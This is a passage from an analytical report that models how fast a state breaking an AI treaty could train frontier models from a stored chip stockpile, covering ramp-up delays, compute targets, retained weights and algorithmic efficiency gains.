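By the end of the ramp this comes to Rr/2. From then on the stockpile adds R every month, so the total is Rr/2 + R(t − d − r), which simplifies to:

total after the ramp = R(t − d − r/2)

A ramp therefore delays training compute by half the ramp's length. In the reference case, R is 1e27 FLOP, d is 1 and r is 2, so the state is two months behind where it would be if every chip had started at month zero.

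| End of month | Share of chips working | Total FLOP | Total with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 1e27 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25e27 | 2e27 |
| 3 | 100% | 1e27 | 3e27 |
| 4 | 100% | 2e27 | 4e27 |
| 6 | 100% | 4e27 | 6e27 |
| 12 | 100% | 10e27 | 12e27 |

The delay costs two-thirds of the possible compute by month three, but only a sixth by the end of a year.

These totals include work done on part of the stockpile during the ramp. A state can use that work for its main model by starting the run on the first chips and periodically restarting it from a checkpoint on more chips. If it waited until every chip was ready, the main run would start at month three and reach 3e27 FLOP by month six. The other 1e27 FLOP could still go to experiments or smaller models.

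The steady ramp is a simplification, but once the ramp is over, its shape affects total compute only through the average wait before a chip starts work. This is because each chip contributes for as long as it has been running. For a steady ramp, the average wait is d + r/2, which is two months in the reference case. This can be compared directly with the lag between chip sales and operation, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 6 months, with three months as typical. The reference case is therefore towards the fast end.

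The commercial lag is only a rough guide. Epoch AI says detailed evidence is lacking, and one of its main references is CoreWeave, which once reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. The lag can also include assembling chips into servers, so a state that had stored complete servers could have a shorter wait. However, buyers normally order chips for a particular building, while a state emptying a warehouse might have to find room for everything at once, which would lengthen the wait. If the average wait were three months and the ramp had ended by month six, the total at that point would be 3e27 FLOP instead of 4e27.

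The next table applies the formulas to four ways of storing the same million chips. The delays are illustrative but roughly match the build times above. The last row uses the early pace and planned completion date of Colossus 2, so it is optimistic for most builders.

| Storage | Dead time | Ramp | Total by month 3 | By month 6 | By month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place, power and cooling intact | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2e27 | 5e27 | 11e27 |
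| Reference case | 1 month | 2 months | 1e27 | 4e27 | 10e27 |
| Warehouse, powered shells ready | 2 months | 4 months | 0.13e27 | 2e27 | 8e27 |
| Warehouse, new site needed | 6 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 | 3e27 |

By month three, chips sealed in place have done about 16 times as much training as chips moved from a warehouse into empty shells. By month twelve, the difference is less than 40%. Warehouse storage therefore gives other governments more time at the start, but limits a state much less if they leave it alone for a year.

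The same formulas can account for ageing and missing parts. If a tenth of the million chips were unusable, the total at month six would fall from 4e27 to 3.6e27 FLOP. If instead a shortage of network parts stretched the ramp from two months to three, the total would fall to 3.5e27 FLOP.

### When delay matters more than the number of chips

Rearranging the second formula gives the time needed to accumulate any amount of compute C that is too large to reach during the ramp:

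time = d + r/2 + C/R

The first two terms are the delay, which is the same for every stockpile with the same dead time and ramp. The last term is the computing time, which halves when the number of chips doubles. The computing time is by far the largest term for a small stockpile, but it shrinks as the stockpile grows, until the delay is most of the wait.

For example, with the reference case's delays, a state with a stockpile of more than a million chips reaches 1e27 FLOP before the ramp ends, so the rows for those stockpiles use the first formula.

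| Usable H100e | Time to 1e27 FLOP | Time saved by doubling the chips | Time saved by removing the dead month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 500,000 | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 1 million | 3 months | 0.6 months | 1 month |
| 10 million | 1.6 months | 0.2 months | 1 month |

For a target of 1e27 FLOP, a state would gain more from starting a month sooner than from doubling its stockpile only if it had more than 500,000 chips. This threshold rises in proportion to the compute required, so for 1e28 FLOP it would be 5 million chips.

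The last row of the table is generous, because it assumes that a state could install 10 million chips in two months, the same time as 1 million. That is 5 million a month, over four times the rate at which chipmakers sold them in 2025. It might be possible if all the chips were still in their data centres. If they were in a warehouse, the number of halls and crews would probably limit how fast the state could install them.

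If that maximum is 500,000 chips a month, as in the reference case, a stockpile of 10 million would take 20 months to install. For the first three months, its total would be the same as that of a 1-million-chip stockpile, because the same number of chips would be running. At month six it would be 6.25e27 FLOP, compared with 4e27 for the smaller stockpile and 4e28 if the state could install all 10 million chips in two months. Extra chips would therefore not help the state in the first three months, but more empty halls with power would help it a great deal.

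## How much training compute the breakout has to reach

The reference stockpile produces 4e27 FLOP in six months. Whether that should worry other governments depends on how much training compute the breakout has to reach. People who discuss breakout use at least four different targets, ranging from 1e24 FLOP to an unknown amount.

### Four possible targets

The lowest threshold is an agreement's legal cap on training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 1e24 FLOP, which the state in the reference case passes about two days after its first chips start work. With 10,000 chips instead of a million, it would take just under three weeks. A cap this low helps inspectors because almost any serious training run breaks it, but a state that has only just passed it hasn't built anything remarkable, since DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much compute. California's SB 53 and New York's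 RAISE Act use a higher threshold of 1e26 FLOP, but they don't ban runs above it. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, developers take on safety duties at that threshold.

The frozen frontier means the most capable models that existed when the agreement halted progress. Because this target is fixed, even a small stockpile is eventually enough to reach it if other governments don't intervene. A country whose companies were a year behind would catch up with the leaders, but the leaders' own country would gain nothing, since it presumably still has their models. The parties would have to decide whether unreleased models count. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index of combined benchmark results, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. That gap is wider than the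 one between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

If some development continues, because the agreement permits it or because some countries never joined, the state has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing, so a sealed stockpile loses value every month.

Most supporters of an agreement fear a capability above both frontiers, such as an AI system that can improve itself without human help or guide someone through making a pandemic virus. Nobody knows how much compute that takes. It might take many times what today's best models used, or a better-trained version of an existing model might be enough. An agreement could partly avoid the problem by setting its limits in time instead of FLOP. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and an AI agreement could aim to keep every party two or three years away from a dangerous model. Setting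 the limits would still require guessing how much compute such a model needs, but the parties could leave a wide margin and tighten the limits if a discovery reduced the compute needed.

### What frontier models have used

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Where it can, Epoch AI calculates it from the model's parameters and training data, as in the calculation for Beam above, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. It used the second method for its GPT-4 figure of 2.1e25 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Those numbers give 2.1e25 FLOP if utilisation was about a third.

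Other estimates are less precise. Anthropic said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. When it has no other evidence, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which now include most of the models that matter here.

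The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Figures for the leading models of 2026 are higher but rest on weaker evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times estimate of nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An outside estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is about 1.3e27 FLOP, assuming that 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in Amazon's chips, trained for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak. The cluster size is itself a guess, based on how much computing the leading companies had in late 2025.

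On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed information about training compute that doesn't fit well with these figures. The disclosure, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also included the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many used considerably less. If such a model defines the frozen frontier, the target is at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

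"Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, argues in a reply to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that the statement is compatible with Mythos and Fable having used more than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov supposes 3e26 for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5e27 for the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Since Nesov groups Mythos and Fable together, the 3e26 and the 1.3e27 may be competing guesses about much the same training run.

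| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Chips and length of run |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 1e26 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3e26 | Nesov's supposition |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | Epoch AI, rated high-precision |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 1e27 | New York Times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3e27 | Assumed cluster, 8-bit arithmetic |

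The last row uses the H100's 8-bit rate, which is double the reference rate, so it must be corrected for any comparison with the reference case. The assumed Mythos run took 600,000 chip-months, while the reference case would need 1.3 million for the same number of operations. The reference case would therefore overstate the time for a state that could train at 8 bits just as well.

The long-run trend is steadier than the individual estimates. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its earlier study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found 5.3-fold growth a year from 2010 to May 2024. But the newest figures fall short of the trend. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, roughly three times the estimate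 for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run.

### How long each target takes

The table applies the reference delays to three stockpile sizes. The last row is only an illustration of a dangerous level, about ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

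| Target | FLOP | 1 million H100e | 100,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's cap | 1e24 | 1.1 months | 1.2 months | 1.6 months |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 1e26 | 1.6 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 2.4 months | 7 months | 52 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1e27 | 3 months | 12 months | 102 months |
| Claude Mythos 5, outside estimate | 1.3e27 | 3.3 months | 15 months | 11 years |
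| Illustrative dangerous level | 1e28 | 12 months | 102 months | over 80 years |

A government worried only about the legal cap would consider even 10,000 chips intolerable, whereas one worried about Grok 4's level of compute could ignore that many for years. A stockpile of 100,000 chips (the middle column) reaches the frozen frontier in 3 months or in 15, depending on which estimate of the frontier is right, and other governments could organise a great deal in the additional year. For a million chips, the choice of estimate changes the time by less than two months, because most of the wait is dead time and ramp.

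Ordinary estimation error also changes the timing much more for a stockpile of 100,000 chips than for the reference stockpile. If the 5e26 figure were off by a factor of 2.2, which is typical of benchmark-based estimates, the true target would be between 2.3e26 and 1.1e27 FLOP. The reference stockpile would get there between months 2 and 3.1, but 100,000 chips could take from 4 to 13 months. If the state trained at 8 bits as efficiently as the Mythos estimate assumes, the reference stockpile would match Mythos at month 2.6 instead of 3.3.

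A state that has broken out can also put a larger share of its chips into one training run than a company can, because it has no customers to serve. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and You thought that tying up about half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them to serve users and run experiments.

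Because the frontier keeps growing, the date of the breakout matters as much as the number of chips. Suppose the frontier stood at 1e27 FLOP when the chips went into storage and grew fivefold a year afterwards. If the breakout came one year later, the reference stockpile would need 7 months to match the frontier as it stood on the day of the breakout. It would need 27 months if the breakout came after two years, and more than a decade if it came after three. If the frontier grew fourfold a year instead, the stockpile would need 18 months after a two-year wait.

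Rivals would keep training in the meantime, so the frontier would grow by about 14% a month. The stockpile adds a fixed amount of compute each month once it is fully running, so the state either catches up fairly soon or never does. With the reference delays, the stockpile's monthly output has to be at least 48% of the frontier's compute at breakout to catch up. For a frontier at 1e27 FLOP, this means about 480,000 chips, which would catch up after nine and a half months. A million chips would catch up after 3.6 months. But if the state waited a year before breaking out, the frontier would be at 5e27 FLOP and a million chips would never catch up.

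The data centres for that kind of growth are under construction. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, compared with about 48 for the reference stockpile. But an agreement that permitted any development at all would presumably slow it, and if Kaplan is right about runs under 1e26 FLOP, the frontier could advance without more compute per run. A state would then lack its rivals' methods, and a larger stockpile would help only by letting it run more experiments to rediscover them.

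### What the final run leaves out

All these targets share a weakness, because "training compute" normally covers only the final run, which produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development, including experiments, probably used more. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

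Experiments are probably the largest omission. Before a company commits months of computing to one model, its researchers test designs, data mixtures and training settings on smaller ones. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has described this as essential before a costly pretraining run. Grok 4 may show what happens without enough experiments. Its pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed missing algorithmic improvements. A state that reached 5e26 FLOP with poor training methods could likewise end up with a worse model than that much compute would normally produce.

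The estimate also omits failed runs. The 40% utilisation in the reference case allows for crashes and restarts within a run, but not for a whole run that engineers abandon after a month because the model has stopped improving. Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, also uses compute.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because some compute figures include it and others don't. backslashN notes that Anthropic's limit of 1e26 FLOP includes it, whereas the 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos 5 covers only pretraining. Including it used to make little difference, but Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of post-training, the stages after pretraining, was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning took more than twice as much chip-time as its pretraining, though it probably used less arithmetic per chip-hour.

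Epoch AI's data on developers' computing give a rough idea of how much to add. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs, and says other companies show the same pattern. That would make total research and development compute more than twice the compute used for final runs.

A cruder calculation gives a much higher figure. OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Assuming steady growth, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, and roughly half of that went to research and development. At the reference rate, 450,000 H100e would have performed 5.4e27 FLOP in the year. That is about 11 times the compute of Grok 4's final run, which no known OpenAI run of 2025 exceeded. But this total covers every model OpenAI worked on that year, and research that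 might pay off only later, so it overstates what any one model needed.

The multiplier is therefore between 2 and about 10, and probably near the bottom of that range for a state that mainly wants to copy a known recipe. Such a state could lower it further by running some experiments on permitted chips before month zero. Secrecy raises the multiplier, since a state that doesn't know how its rivals trained their models has to find out for itself. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, along with other figures on its internal progress, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other companies did the same, outsiders could narrow the range considerably.

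With a multiplier of 3, matching Grok 4 takes 1.5e27 FLOP in total:

| Multiplier | Total FLOP | 1 million H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (final run only) | 5e26 | 2.4 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 1.5e27 | 3.5 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 5e27 | 7 months | 52 months |

A multiplier of 3 delays the reference stockpile by only about five weeks, because it produces 1e27 FLOP in its first three months and small experiments run well on a half-built cluster. The final run would take half a month on all one million chips. In practice it would take longer, because the failures and oversized batches described earlier would keep a single run from using that many chips efficiently. With 100,000 chips, the extra research adds ten months.

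### Starting from weights the state already has

Every calculation so far has assumed that the state trains its model from scratch. A state that still has the weights of an existing model (the numbers set during training) can start from that model instead. It then has the frozen frontier, or whatever part of it those weights represent, without any training, and needs compute only for the increment between that model and the one it wants.

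How much compute the existing weights save depends on how the state plans to improve the model. If it continues pretraining, the saving is modest. Suppose it has the weights of a model trained with 5e26 FLOP and wants one trained with 1.3e27. In the best case, where continued training works as well as starting afresh, it still needs 8e26 FLOP. The reference stockpile supplies that much by month 2.8, instead of month 3.3 for the full run, and 100,000 chips do so by month 10 instead of 15. For a fivefold increase in compute, which is a typical year's growth, the old weights cover only a fifth of the total. A larger model with a new design might not be able to use them at all.

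Retained weights are most valuable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, its counterpart with additional training in reasoning. For a small amount of extra compute, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering.

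The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published also indicate that developers can get much more out of a base model after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

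Suppose a state has the weights of a model trained with 1e27 FLOP and can reach its goal with another 1e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. With 100,000 chips, it would finish at month 3. Without the weights, it would need 1.1e27 FLOP and finish at month 13. With a million chips, it would take 1.6 months with the weights and 3.1 months without them. The smaller stockpile with the weights would therefore be about as fast as the larger one without them. An agreement that counts only chips would not account for the weights, which in this example save a state with 100,000 chips about as much time as 900,000 more chips would.

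For this reason, some proposals would destroy the weights of the most capable models as well as control chips. A state that broke out would then have to start from a less capable model, so it would need more time to build a dangerous one. It also couldn't use the destroyed models to help with its research. An agreement could therefore allow more stored chips.

The main objection to destroying model weights is that inspectors could hardly verify it. A million H100s fill thousands of racks, but Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about a terabyte at 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with access to the files could have kept a copy. A state breaking out could also still start from the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The closed models' owners would lose products with over a billion users, unless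 the agreement left them older models to sell. Destroying weights would still slow a state that had never had access to them and would otherwise try to steal them.

Retained weights are part of why backslashN's post caused some alarm. The post considers Plan A, a proposal in which developers share algorithmic progress publicly because every cluster large enough to exploit it is monitored. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less than 1e26 FLOP, much smaller clusters could become dangerous, perhaps soon. Nesov answers that if dangerous capabilities require a model at Fable 5's level or above, the required compute is still about 1e26 FLOP, even with the better methods of 2026. That is somewhat reassuring about a small hidden cluster, since 10,000 chips would need a year. It is much less reassuring about a sealed stockpile of a million chips, which would need under seven weeks with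 the reference delays, or about a state that already has the weights.

### How long a training run can last

The table of targets includes waits of 15, 52 and 102 months, all far longer than any company has spent training one model. Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest training run that makes economic sense is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The reasoning is about when to start. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and train with better chips and better methods. Let L be the length of the run in years and g the continuous rate at which chips and methods improve. For a fixed finishing date, the useful training is proportional to

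L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together these come to 4.05-fold a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4. The best length is then 1/1.4 years, about 8.6 months. Frontier runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach this limit around 2027.

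The limit is weaker for a state using a stockpile. It already has its chips, and sanctions would probably stop it from buying better ones, so it has little reason to wait for new hardware. Removing chip improvement from the formula extends the best training run length to 10.9 months. If the agreement had also slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would be about two and a half years. With no algorithmic progress, the formula would set no limit.

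At the ordinary limit on run length, the number of chips caps how much compute a model can be trained with. With the reference ramp, a run that ends 8.6 months after the first chips start produces as much compute as 7.6 months at full output. A million chips would reach 7.6e27 FLOP, more than any estimate for an existing model. 100,000 chips would reach 7.6e26, enough to match Grok 4 but not the 1.3e27 estimated for Mythos 5, which would take about 170,000 chips. A state with fewer chips could still reach that figure with a longer run, but it would have to keep its cluster working, and keep other governments from stopping it, for more than a year.

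A state could also adopt a better data mixture or training method in month ten without discarding the first nine months of work, by continuing pretraining from its existing model. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic already develop new versions of their models this way. A fundamentally different model design would probably mean starting again.

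## How better algorithms shrink the stockpile that matters

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a sealed stockpile that was too small to matter at first can become large enough later, even if no one adds a chip. Published estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 1.5-fold to more than tenfold a year.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

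Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability. Suppose a model takes 9e26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency triples every year, an equally capable model will take 3e26 FLOP next year and 1e26 the year after. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency also includes gains from better training data.

Effective compute counts the same efficiency gain as extra output instead of a lower target. It is the physical training FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. The reference stockpile performs 4e27 FLOP in its first six months. If the breakout came two years after the base year and efficiency had tripled each year, that would be equivalent to 3.6e28 FLOP of base-year training. Lowering the target and also raising the output would count the gain twice, so the estimates here lower only the target and keep the output in physical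 FLOP.

Some algorithmic improvements raise utilisation without lowering the target. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the central steps in a language model. It saves time without changing the number of FLOP.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, doesn't fit the definition well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, and distillation alone doesn't take a developer beyond it, so catching up this way takes much less compute than advancing.

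### The critical stockpile

The critical stockpile is the smallest number of sealed chips that reaches the target compute within the response window, the time other governments need to detect a breakout, decide and act. Let C be the target, F the output of one chip in a month at full rate, and W the window in months, with d and r still the dead time and the ramp. By the end of the window, N chips have performed N × F × (W − d − r/2) FLOP. Setting this equal to C and solving for N gives:

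critical stockpile = C / (F × (W − d − r/2))

If efficiency grows g-fold a year, the target after y years is C/g^y, so:

critical stockpile after y years = C / (F × (W − d − r/2) × g^y)

This formula holds when the window is at least as long as the dead time plus the ramp, which total three months in the reference case. For a shorter window, the ramp formula applies and the critical stockpile is 2rC / (F × (W − d)² × g^y).

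For example, if the state has six months to reach 5e26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4, it needs 125,000 chips. Each chip contributes 4e21 FLOP in that time, the equivalent of four months at full rate. The table shows how the number of chips needed falls as algorithms improve.

| Years after sealing | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| 1 | 83,000 | 63,000 | 42,000 |
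| 2 | 56,000 | 31,000 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 37,000 | 16,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 7,800 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 16,500 | 3,900 | 500 |

After five years, the answer at g = 1.5 is 32 times the answer at g = 3. No other uncertainty in the calculation grows like this. Utilisation of 20% instead of 40% would double every number in the table. If the state needed three times the compute of the final run to allow for experiments, every number would triple. At g = 3, one year of progress offsets a tripling, so the state would reach each row a year later than the table shows.

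### Why a fixed chip limit loses its meaning

Suppose an agreement allows each party to store 100,000 H100e. A state that broke out on the day it took effect would need seven months to reach the target, one month longer than the six-month window. With algorithmic progress, the limit would stop being low enough after about 10 weeks at g = 3, or between six and seven months at g = 1.5. A limit of 10,000 chips would last a little over two years at g = 3 and about six years at g = 1.5. After about eight years of progress at g = 3, even the 16 H100e that the draft treaty would let people keep unmonitored could reach the target within six months.

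Better algorithms shorten the wait least for large stockpiles, because most of that wait is dead time and ramp-up. The next table shows the time from breakout to the same capability at g = 3.

| Breakout after | 1 million H100e | 100,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2.4 months | 7 months | 52 months |
| 1 year | 1.8 months | 3.7 months | 19 months |
| 2 years | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 7.6 months |
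| 3 years | 1.3 months | 1.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 5 years | 1.1 months | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |

A million chips were already more than enough at the start, when 10,000 were far too few. After five years of better algorithms, 10,000 chips are faster than a million were at first. A state could probably install 10,000 chips in less than three months, which would further shorten the times in the last column.

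A stockpile of five hundred chips might be enough to train the model, but it could run far fewer copies afterward than a million chips could. This would matter if the state wanted the model to do a lot of work.

### How researchers measure the gains

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted statistical models to data on about 230 language models, relating each one's size, amount of training data and date to how well it predicted text. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, usually rounded to three, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

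The study covers only pretraining, and its result depends on the statistical model. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describes dozens of alternative models that gave a wide range of rates. With later data added, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The method also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at a given date, which has turned out to be particularly doubtful because those with the most compute may also have the best methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower.

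Other estimates are also near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold figure that other researchers derived from falling prices. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold. But a 2025 study by Ho and others, which used newer models and measured benchmark performance, gave a main estimate of sixfold a year.

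A more direct method is to pick a capability level and track how the least compute anyone has used to reach it falls over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

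These numbers measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can repeat a capability with less compute, which is what a breakout aimed at the frozen frontier would be doing. But the individual results ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the trends at some capability levels were based on only two models. One critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, which made their successors look efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic was still sceptical of the method, but predicted that the compute needed for one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

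Experiments give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data produced a 12-fold gain, and better model designs produced a 3.7-fold gain. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

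The next table applies the formula to these estimates over two years, because at the fastest rates the critical stockpile would fall below one chip within five years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Critical stockpile after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 49,000 |
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.9 | 35,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1 | 28,000 |
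| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 16,000 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess including post-training | 10 | 1,250 |
| Scher, median catch-up rate | 16 | 490 |

The tenfold guess has an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and its author admits that it could change from one day to the next. The same article gives a reason to doubt that such a rate can last. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are fairly similar. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b implies a smaller gain of two- to fivefold a year. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored much better on a test of general knowledge.

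Fast catch-up also casts doubt on the starting figure of 125,000 chips. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A month later, GPT-5 scored 150 with about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. In September, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 145 with an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The uncertainty ranges for Grok 4 and the DeepSeek model overlap. Matching GPT-5's compute in six months would take 25,000 chips, and matching DeepSeek's would take about 950.

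Benchmark scores probably exaggerate this difference, since developers can tune a model to score well on tests, and DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. Still, the 125,000 figure applies to a state that trains about as inefficiently as xAI did. A state with better methods on the day of the breakout would start further down the table.

### What the pretraining-loss records add

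In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which makes it more consistent than a series of public benchmarks. METR, an evaluation organisation, then analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

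Better methods may not explain all of that acceleration, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. If they did explain all of it, g would have risen a great deal recently, and historical averages would make the critical stockpile look too large. To estimate g from the record, an outsider would need to know how much compute each model used and how loss responds to compute when the methods stay the same.

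There is also a less dramatic explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The company could then use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. If so, the slope before February is too low and the slope afterwards is too high. Averaged over the whole period, the fall is roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate. That average would be a better guide to several years of chip storage than the slope of the last nine months, though it still isn't a value of g.

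Kaplan considers loss good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect later gains, such as those that separate o3 from GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. The timing also suggests that loss doesn't capture these gains. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and nearly two years before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

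Over a short period, gains after pretraining can look like sudden steps. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, though they used more computing for each answer. Another step of that size would cut the critical stockpile from 125,000 chips to 12,500 at once. With smooth progress at g = 3, the same drop would take about two years.

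### Whether gains at one scale hold at another

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, changing one component at a time, and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Together, the changes improved efficiency 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for other improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, far below the historical gain of 22,000-fold.

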